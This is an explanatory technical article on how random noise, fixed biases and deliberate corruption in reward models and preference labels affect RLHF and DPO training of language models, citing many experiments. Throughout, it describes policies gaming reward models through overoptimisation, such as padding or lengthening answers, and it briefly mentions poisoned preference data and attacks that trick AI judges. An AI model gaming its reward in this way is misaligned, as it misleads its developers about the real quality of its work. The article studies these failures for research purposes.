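# How noisy or corrupted reward models affect preference-based training of language models

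## How a reward model steers preference-based training

Preference-based training is a late stage in making a chat-style language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate written examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference-based training adjusts the model further using comparisons of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In early versions of the method, people made these comparisons. But human judgement is slow and expensive, and a single training run can require hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to judge answers in place of people.

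The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Training often proceeds in rounds. In each round, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. There are so many scores that people check few of them, if any. The update uses the scores as if they were correct, so the reward model's mistakes, random or systematic, affect the policy that writes the next round's answers. How much harm a mistake does depends a good deal on how training uses the scores.

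### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Preference-based training usually uses comparisons because raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to pick the better of two answers (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*).

Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Most of the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B is

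P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, four points 98%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The formula also allows for honest disagreement, since the lower-scored answer wins some of the time. It cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because giving each answer a single score cannot produce such a cycle. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not fully capture human preference and use it as a workable approximation.

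To build a reward model, developers typically take a copy of a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. They then train it on preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), which shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. Dong and colleagues built a reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels. It chose the right answer in 99.4% of ordinary chat pairs, 87.8% of safety pairs and 86.4% of reasoning pairs. In a deliberately hard chat category it was right only 65.1% of the time, so it would have labeled about one in three of those pairs backwards.

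### Two uses for the scores

The older use is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the policy's parameters towards answers with higher scores. Developers do not let it maximise the bare score. For each answer y to a prompt x, it maximises

r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

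Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, an earlier version of the policy, usually the one that training started from. The second term is the KL penalty. Its log ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, equals the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is a little over seven times as likely as the reference model to give some answer, the natural log of the ratio is about 2, and at β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.2.

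The penalty has a direct bearing on reward errors. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), it keeps the policy from straying too far from the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. How firmly it does so varies a great deal in practice. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set β to 0.0001, at which the answer in the example would lose 0.0002 points. (Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, so values of β compare only roughly across experiments.)

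A reward model can also label preference data. It scores several answers to a prompt, and the scores determine which answer is labelled preferred and which rejected. The standard version then discards the scores. Doubling every score would double the weight of the reward relative to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but it would not change any labels. Similarly, an answer that leads by 0.01 points gets the same label as one that leads by five. A scoring error therefore affects a labelled dataset only if it changes which answers are paired or which answer in a pair is preferred, whereas in reinforcement learning any error that differs between answers to the same prompt changes the training objective.

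### The DPO loss

Labelled pairs need a training method that can use them, and direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the one that most of the work on training in rounds relies on. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the reinforcement-learning objective above. That objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the equation yields the reward in terms of the policy:

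r(x, y) = β × log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term would be hopeless to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference it cancels. The log ratio therefore works as a score in its own right, which the literature calls the implicit reward, and it can go straight into the loss that otherwise trains a reward model. For one pair the DPO loss is

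loss = −log σ( β × ( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer (w for "winner"), and y_l is the rejected one (l for "loser"). Training changes only the policy, π, while the reference model, π_ref, stays frozen. The constant β is the same as in the KL penalty, and σ is again the logistic function. The quantity inside σ is the margin, which is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs in the dataset.

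In DPO, a large β holds the policy near the reference model because small shifts in probability are enough to make the loss small. Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-probability ratio to the reference is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected answer about one twentieth of its reference probability. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. It was log 2, about 0.69, when training began, because the policy and reference model were identical and both ratios were zero. With β = 1, the same two shifts would have produced a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01, leaving almost nothing further to gain from the pair. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments, and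 0.1 is common in later work.

Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(−margin). This weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 in the example. It rises above 0.5 when the policy's ranking of a pair contradicts the label, even if the label is incorrect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

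The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss of 0.47 as ratios of +2 and −3, even though in the first case the preferred answer has become less likely than it was before training. DPO can therefore reduce its loss mostly by making the rejected answers less likely.

### One round of iterative DPO

The original form of DPO runs once on an existing dataset, and iterative DPO repeats it in a loop. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version of the loop and introduces a method for switching between several reward models during training. The recipe of Dong and colleagues gives concrete settings for the loop.

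At the start of each round, the current policy writes n answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. The reward model then scores every answer. Dong and colleagues ranked eight answers per prompt and used 20,000 new prompts in each of three rounds. They sampled half of the answers at a higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get more variety.

The next step is to form preference pairs from the scored answers, and methods differ. Dong and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for each prompt and dropped the pair if the two were identical. Nguyen and colleagues drew ten random pairs per prompt and treated the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. Taking the extremes gives the clearest contrast when the scores are right, but it makes an answer with a badly inflated score especially likely to be preferred, because the top-scoring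 answer is always chosen.

The policy then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss. For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues add a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, which works against the suppression effect just described. Dong and colleagues train on the new pairs and those from all earlier rounds.

Finally, the trained policy becomes the reference model for the next round and generates the next batch of answers. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, treat this as the standard arrangement and run it for three rounds at β = 0.1. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to describe the internal features of other language models, runs two rounds, and the first-round model generates the second round's pairs and serves as its reference. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), which tracks personality traits over repeated training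 cycles, the reference is the model each cycle starts from, which in one variant is always the original model. Dong and colleagues carry the policy forward between rounds but keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout.

Moving the reference model between rounds limits how far the policy travels in each round but not in total. Suppose the two answers from the worked example come up again in the second round. If the reference model has moved, both log ratios are back at zero, the loss is back at 0.69, and the training update is as strong as it was at the start of the first round. A second round with the same effect would make the preferred answer about 55 times as likely as it was in the original model. If the reference model has stayed fixed, the pair starts the second round with a margin of 0.5, so the training update is weaker.

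### Why DPO needs a reward model here

In its original setting, DPO does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues worked mostly from existing human labels, including a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. Iterative DPO uses new answers in every round, which nobody has labelled.

The policy moves away from the old dataset during training, so staying with that dataset is not a good way to avoid the problem. Dong and colleagues point to a figure from Anthropic's early training runs, in which the policy's probability for an answer was on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the starting model's. Pairs that the starting model wrote cover little of what such a policy produces. Fresh answers from the policy fix that, but most budgets can't cover human labels for them, so a model labels them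 instead. This model need not be a purpose-built reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes "self-rewarding" systems in which the policy grades its own answers in response to a written prompt.

DPO gives the policy an implicit reward, which could rank the new answers without a separate reward model. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared the implicit reward of a DPO policy with an ordinary reward model. They trained both on the same data from the same starting checkpoint, and used a larger reward model as the source of true preferences. Given between 2 and 16 new answers to a prompt, the separate reward model identified the best and the worst more accurately at every setting.

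The same experiments compared DPO on the fixed dataset with three rounds of iterative DPO, using a policy of 2.8 billion parameters. The fixed-dataset version won an average of 63% of comparisons against the starting model and the dataset's preferred answers. The iterative version won 41% after its first round, 62% after its second and 73% after its third, but took nearly three times as long to train. Its final advantage is a little puzzling, because the reward model was trained on the same dataset and so could not have contained any information about preferences that the dataset lacked.

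Dong and colleagues had earlier conjectured that a reward model simply generalises better than a policy does, and Zhang and colleagues offer a reason. A reward model reduces each answer to one number through a small final layer. The implicit reward is a sum over every word-piece in the answer, computed through a layer that covers the whole vocabulary, and so it has far more freedom to fit accidents of the data. When they trained both on randomly flipped labels, the DPO policy could memorise the labels completely and the reward model could not. I would expect the advantage to be somewhat smaller outside the laboratory, 

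because in these experiments the true preferences and the reward model both followed the Bradley-Terry formula, a match that human judges do not guarantee.

A reward model's advantage can also fade as the policy changes. The reward models of Dong and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues stay fixed for the whole run, so by the third round they are scoring answers from a policy that did not exist when they were trained. Wolf and colleagues study retraining the reward model during reinforcement learning. In each of four rounds, they collect new preference labels on the latest policy's answers, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges, and retrain the working reward model before policy training resumes.

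## Kinds of error in a reward signal

A reward signal is in error when it departs from the judgement it stands in for. That judgement might be an expert's verdict or, in an experiment, the score of a model whose scores count as true by definition (the gold reward). Five kinds of error come up in work on preference-based training:

- Fresh noise on scores: each score lands a random distance above or below the true one, and scoring the same answer again produces a new mistake.
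- Uniform label flips: every preference pair has the same chance of carrying the wrong label, whatever the two answers contain. This chance is the flip rate.
- Pair-dependent flips: the chance of a wrong label varies from pair to pair, for instance because some pairs are closer in quality or harder to read.
- Fixed error: the same answer gets the same wrong score every time, often because of a feature such as its length.
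- Deliberate corruption: somebody alters the preference data on purpose to change what the model learns.

These kinds of error overlap, and one can turn into another. Noisy scores become flipped labels when a developer builds preference pairs from them, and flipped labels in a reward model's training data can leave the trained reward model with a fixed error. An error's effect on the policy depends mostly on whether the error repeats.

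### Fresh noise and fixed error

Suppose a policy pads one answer in ten with filler, and a padded answer is always worse than an unpadded one. If we pair answers at random, 18% of the pairs contain one answer of each type (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A reward model with fresh noise that picks the wrong answer in a random 18% of all pairs has an accuracy of 82%. So does a reward model with a fixed error that picks the padded answer in every mixed pair and ranks all other pairs correctly.

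Under the noisy model, padded answers lose 82% of the mixed pairs, so training still makes padding rarer, but more slowly than with perfect labels. Under the biased model, padded answers win every mixed pair, so each update makes padding more common. When the policy pads half its answers, half of the pairs are mixed and the biased model's accuracy has fallen to 50%, while the noisy model's is still 82%. If training continues until nearly every answer is padded, mixed pairs become rare and the biased model's accuracy on the policy's answers rises back towards 100%. A developer who first measured accuracy at that point would get a high score even though the policy pads nearly every answer.

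Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define the distinction similarly. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is truly right, not on the prompt or anything else about the answer. Otherwise the error is systematic. Random error rates stay constant during training, while systematic ones can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

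They tested this with reinforcement learning on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, with errors the researchers had built in. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final result. In one version with systematic errors, the program also accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it covered errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. The program now made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models trained on it ended up worse, probably because the one-sided range pushed them towards over- or underestimating. This is a small task with planted errors and all-or-nothing rewards, but it is a clear case of a lower starting error rate leading to a worse policy.

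*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatically checked rewards, also finds that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so it is not entirely independent support. It calls a systematic error exploitable when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

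A trained reward model has almost no fresh noise in the strict sense, because it gives the same answer the same score each time, apart from small numerical differences. Fresh noise comes from human raters and from language models that judge by sampling a written verdict. But many of a reward model's fixed mistakes behave much like fresh noise, because they concern the wording of one particular answer, and a policy that never writes that answer again gains no further reward from them. The dangerous mistakes involve features the policy can reproduce across many prompts, such as padding.

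Benchmark accuracy does not distinguish the two kinds of error. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset with different shares of the labels flipped at random. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the others as imperfect proxies. More accurate proxies tended to give better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.61 under PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy could give policies of quite different quality. Although the labels were flipped at random, the resulting errors in each reward model were fixed once it was trained.

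*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on a ready-made collection of answers, while in training the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Accuracy also counts every misranking equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified policy that some errors do no harm. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes barely affects training. A score that is too low for a mediocre answer can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on that answer.

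### From noisy scores to flipped labels

A short calculation gives the chance that fresh noise on scores flips a label. Let answer A be truly better than answer B by a gap g. Add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation s to each score. The reported gap is then g plus the difference between the two noise terms. Variances of independent terms add, so this difference has variance 2s² and standard deviation s√2. The label flips when the reported gap falls below zero, which happens with probability

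P(flip) = Φ( −g / (s√2) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Only the ratio of g to s matters, so doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the gap.

| True gap g | Flip probability at s = 0.3 | Flip probability at s = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 41% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 12% |

The noise therefore falls mainly on close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm because the two answers are nearly equally good. A dataset's flip rate is the average of the flip rates across all its pairs' score gaps. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses this kind of noise to represent a reward model's failure to match the true scores. On pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, flipping 20% of the labels took noise with a standard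 deviation of 1.55, and flipping 40% took 6.5. Once the flip rate for close pairs is near 50%, further flips have to come from pairs with larger gaps, which takes much more noise.

The formula assumes that the errors on the two answers are independent, whereas an error that raises both scores equally cancels out. It also assumes that the developer chooses the pair without looking at the scores, so it does not apply directly when the developer pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

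Uniform flips affect clear pairs as often as close ones. At a flip rate of 20%, even a pair with one superb answer and one of gibberish has a one-in-five chance of being mislabeled. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and the flip rate is ε, then A is labeled "preferred" with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). A 90% preference becomes 74% at a flip rate of 20%. Flipping multiplies every pair's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, so preferences reverse only if the flip rate exceeds 50%.

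Flips that depend on the pair can reverse a preference even when the average flip rate is low. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula above but gives each pair its own ε. It estimates ε from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable they are under the policy, and the size of the gap between their implicit rewards, on the reasoning that annotators are more likely to err on long or convoluted text. In this model ε can exceed 50% for some pairs, whereas the flip probability from Gaussian noise on the scores is at most 50%, reached when the gap is zero. If ε exceeds 50% for a recognisable type of pair, collecting more labels only strengthens the wrong conclusion, and a reward model trained on them learns a systematic error.

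Annotators' preference for long answers is an error of this type, though the formula of Xu and colleagues cannot fully capture it. Its features do not depend on the order of the two answers, so it can account for a large difference in length making a pair hard to judge, but not for annotators favoring the longer answer.

### Where fixed errors come from

Fixed errors often start as a slight bias in the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that long answers are over-represented among preferred answers in preference datasets. A reward model can therefore learn to use length as a proxy for quality.

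Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how often such biases make reward models disagree with people. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Then they compared the models' choices with the majority choice of three people. The two differed in 39.4% of cases across all five features, and in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon. They differed in only about 15% of cases for lists, because people liked the lists too, so a preference for lists is not always an error.

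The reward models in that study were all trained on the same preference dataset, and the researchers examined 2,500 of its examples. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Across the five features, the annotators' preferences in the training data had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the rewritten pairs and −0.12 with people's choices.

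The direction of a fixed error can also change from one generation of reward models to the next. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones of about 170 and 480 words. An older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, usually chose the longer correct answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance with the shorter correct answer. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. All five models also penalised hedging, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure".

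Human mistakes can also be fixed errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can shift their judgements in the same direction on the same kinds of prompt. Hiring more raters would not average out this shift if the new raters worked under those conditions too.

### Deliberate corruption

In deliberate corruption, a person chooses which labels to make wrong. Xu and colleagues name malicious changes to annotations as one source of flipped labels, alongside distracted annotators, and they model both the same way. But the flip rate is a poor measure of the damage from deliberate corruption. Random flips partly cancel out, but an attacker has good reason to alter labels in one consistent direction, which makes the result resemble a fixed error.

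Gupta and Joshi report related tests that give some idea of the possible scale. Researchers tried to get language models acting as judges to approve worthless answers. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly approved 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, and GPT-4o 14.6%. The researchers attacked the judges' verdicts and did not alter the training data, so these rates do not carry over to corrupted preference data.

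### How often judges disagree

Human annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing et al., 2025) cites agreement rates of 60–70% from Anthropic and NVIDIA.

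Annotators' disagreement rate differs from their error rate. If two annotators each independently mislabel a fraction e of pairs, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. Agreement of 60–70% would then mean that each annotator is wrong about 18–28% of the time. Gao and colleagues collected estimates of error measured against a trusted answer. In these estimates, crowd workers were wrong 19–37% of the time on one benchmark, and reward models were wrong 21–37% of the time across four datasets.

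Software that looks for suspicious labels gives a much wider range. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab, which flagged 1.44% of the labels in one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and 47.77% in another, SHP. I would not read the higher figure as an error rate, 

because a label can look suspicious when the pair is merely hard or divisive.

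An annotator can also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That looks like fresh noise, and they attribute such ratings to people having no real opinion to report. But they also found a systematic difference in a dataset of harm ratings, where the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may be a ceiling effect, since somebody who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent.

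Reward models also disagree with one another. Nguyen and colleagues compared the preferences of four 7-billion-parameter reward models on answers to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1, using one model's choices as the reference. The model based on Qwen scored 0.77 with Zephyr, 0.58 with Eurus and 0.43 with OLMo. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on evenly balanced pairs, so agreement with OLMo was no better than chance. Differences in taste can explain disagreement when both answers are right, but little of it when only one is. Disagreement appeared to be greater on WildChat, a more varied collection of real user requests.

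High agreement would not have proved the models right, because judges that share a fixed error agree even when they are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges provide the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

### An honest minority view

Suppose five annotators compare a detailed answer with a brief one, and four choose the detailed answer. The fifth has read both carefully, prefers brief answers, and would make the same choice next week. The fifth annotator's choice counts as noise if noise means any disagreement with the majority, but not if it means only careless or inconsistent labeling.

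The label is not random noise, because the annotator would give the same label if asked again. Whether it is an error depends on what the reward model is supposed to predict. If the target is the majority's choice, this annotator is wrong on every pair where brevity decides their choice and reliable on the rest, so the flipped labels depend on the pair and consistently favor the shorter answer. If the target is how people's preferences divide, the label is correct. An 80% preference for the detailed answer corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of about 1.4 points. Deleting the dissenting label would introduce an error for this second target, because the remaining labels would be unanimous and no finite gap fits unanimous labels best, so training could keep widening the gap.

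Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that more than 75% of the disagreements they studied between annotators involved matters such as the preferred level of detail or an unclear prompt. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Yet standard reward models gave similar margins to pairs that divided annotators and pairs they agreed on, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority vote. Keeping the minority's labels is therefore not enough to make a reward model represent the disagreement.

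A single round of labelling often cannot distinguish honest disagreement from carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that a 2–1 split among three annotators could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. Asking the same annotator again helps, because careless answers are more likely to change than settled views. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who reads "helpful" as "informative", while others read it as "emotionally supportive", will pass any test of consistency.

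The fifth annotator's preference for brief answers counts as error only if the developer has decided that the policy should follow the majority. Even then, it is a consistent error rather than noise, and its effect depends on how the developer assigns prompts to annotators. The other annotators' labels outweigh this person's when each annotator's work is spread across all the prompts. But if this person labels every medical question, the reward model will learn that medical answers should be brief, and the policy will learn to write them that way.

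## How experiments corrupt a reward and measure the damage

To measure the harm a wrong score does, experimenters need a correct score to compare it with. Human judges are usually too expensive, because the differences of interest are often only a few percentage points and take a large sample to detect. In most experiments, researchers therefore treat a cheaper source as correct, such as a large reward model, existing labels or the answer key to a maths test. They then either add errors on purpose or study reward models that already make some.

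### A large reward model in place of people

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual way of studying it. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stands in for human judges, and its score is the gold reward. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward. Smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, called proxies, then train on most of these labels. The policy trains only on a proxy's scores. The gold model also scores the policy's answers during training, but only for measurement.

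Gold scores are easy to obtain, so the researchers can track the gold reward through a whole run and find the point where it starts to fall. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the proxy's size or the amount of data it trains on. The proxy's errors don't have to be added by hand, because a small model with limited data cannot fully reproduce a larger model's scores. These errors mostly stay fixed, and a policy can exploit them much as it would in practice.

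The design cannot detect when a policy exploits differences between the gold model and what people want. If the gold model scores padded answers higher, the experiment treats padding as better quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge this limit and add that reward models' scores are correlated with one another, so the results may not carry over to human judges. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and a proxy that shares the gold model's mistakes looks more accurate than it is.

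The gold model's labels also never contradict one another, as human labels sometimes do. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with openly available models, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Wolf and colleagues use the same gold model in their work on repeated rounds of training.

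### Errors added on purpose

The simplest way to add errors is to take pairs with trusted labels and swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. Gao, Alon and Metzler did this at rates from 5% to 50%, using an 11-billion-parameter gold model to provide the true labels. Training at each rate with everything else held constant gives a curve of harm against flip rate.

Experiments with the same flip rate can test quite different things, depending on which training data contains the flipped labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained the policy directly on the flipped pairs with DPO, so the flips acted as random noise in the policy's training. Coste and colleagues flipped labels in the proxies' training data, so the flips affected the policy only through any fixed errors the proxies learned from them. Fu and Xue flipped up to 70% of the labels in each of three rounds, but above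 50% most labels are reversed, so those runs test reversed preferences more than noise.

Adding Gaussian noise to the scores instead concentrates the errors on close pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler also tried a third kind of noise, which leaves the scores unchanged and labels answer A as preferred with probability σ(gap / γ), where the gap is A's lead in gold score and a larger γ makes the labels more random. At γ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the gold scores, and it reverses a little over 20% of the labels on summaries of Reddit posts and nearly 30% on Anthropic's dialogues. An experiment that treats the higher gold score as the only right label therefore counts as error much of the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

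None of these methods favours any particular feature of an answer, so a policy trained directly on the noisy pairs has no consistent mistake to exploit.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their selector, a procedure that chooses one reward signal from a pool for each batch of prompts. The pool contained automatic metrics from ROSCOE, a collection of measures of step-by-step reasoning. They corrupted the pool by gradually adding metrics that had agreed poorly with human judgement in earlier work. This tests whether a selector learns to avoid signals that are useless on every prompt. A harder case would be a reward model that is good on most prompts and badly wrong on a few, because its overall record would show little sign of those errors.

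### Reward models with errors of their own

An experimenter can also train a policy on each of several existing reward models whose accuracy is known. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, did this with four small reward models and judged each policy by how often its answers beat those of the starting model. They also measured each policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

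| Reward model | Accuracy on labelled pairs | Accuracy on maths pairs | Policy's win rate | Policy's GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-RM | 77.6% | 78.8% | 56.0% | 72.8% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 85.3% | 90.1% | 60.4% | 74.5% |
| GRM (Gemma 2, 2B) | 85.9% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 73.9% |
| GRM (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 87.7% | 81.2% | 61.9% | 74.2% |

The most accurate reward model gave the best win rate and the least accurate gave the worst, but the two in between ranked in the opposite order. On GSM8K, the Skywork model did best, as its accuracy on maths pairs would suggest. A single overall accuracy figure can therefore obscure how accurate a reward model is on the pairs relevant to a given task.

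The errors in this design are real, but the reward models differ in much more than accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO results for eight strong reward models whose scores on its benchmark ranged from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. One difference that accuracy doesn't capture is how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the policy's answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that too narrow a spread can hold training back, just as low accuracy can.

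*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removed some of these differences by training its own series of reward models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but a reward model's resistance to exploitation still mattered more than its score on the original RewardBench. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Comparisons like these show that the choice of reward model affects the trained policy, but not how much of that effect is due to the reward model's accuracy.

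### Replaying pairs with known labels

In live training the answers are new, so nobody knows whether a reward model has labelled them correctly. Wu and Lu avoid this problem by replaying 2,939 pairs with known labels from RewardBench 2. Their selector chose one of the four reward models to label each pair, and they trained a policy on the result. They could then compare label accuracy with policy quality. The full selector labelled 88.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 85.7% for a weaker version, and also gave the better policy.

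In replay, the policy does not write the answers it trains on, so it cannot drift towards the kind that the reward models overrate. Wu and Lu also dropped every pair that all four reward models got wrong, which no selector could have labelled correctly, so that a perfect selector would score 100%. As a result, the test cannot measure the damage from errors that all four models share, and every accuracy figure is higher than it would be on the full set.

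### Tasks with checkable answers

The correct answer to a maths problem does not depend on a reward model's judgement. A program compares the policy's final answer with an answer key, and experimenters can corrupt either the program or the key. Egashira and colleagues corrupted the program. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the key, using a model's wrong answers in one version and random whole numbers in another. They also trained on a reward that checks only whether the answer is in the required format. This is a useful control because it shows how much of an improvement comes from learning the format rather than learning to find the answer.

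Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that matches plain-language questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Comparing training on the original and corrected versions of the same examples isolates the effect of real human mistakes, which artificial noise cannot do.

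However, most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. An automatic check of the final answer also doesn't measure tone, flattery or padding, and many of the systematic errors in reward models involve these features.

### Measuring the result

Researchers usually show overoptimisation by plotting the gold and proxy rewards against the KL divergence from the starting policy. Both rewards rise at first, but later the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off or falls. The gap between them shows how much of the apparent gain is false. KL divergence is a better horizontal axis than the number of training steps because the distance a policy moves in one step depends on settings such as the learning rate.

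But KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, with no training at all. The usual formula for its KL divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, which gives a KL divergence of only 8.4, while some of their PPO runs passed 150. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. A policy's KL divergence can also grow large without either reward changing, and a small, well-targeted change to the policy can alter its behaviour a great deal while KL divergence stays low. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

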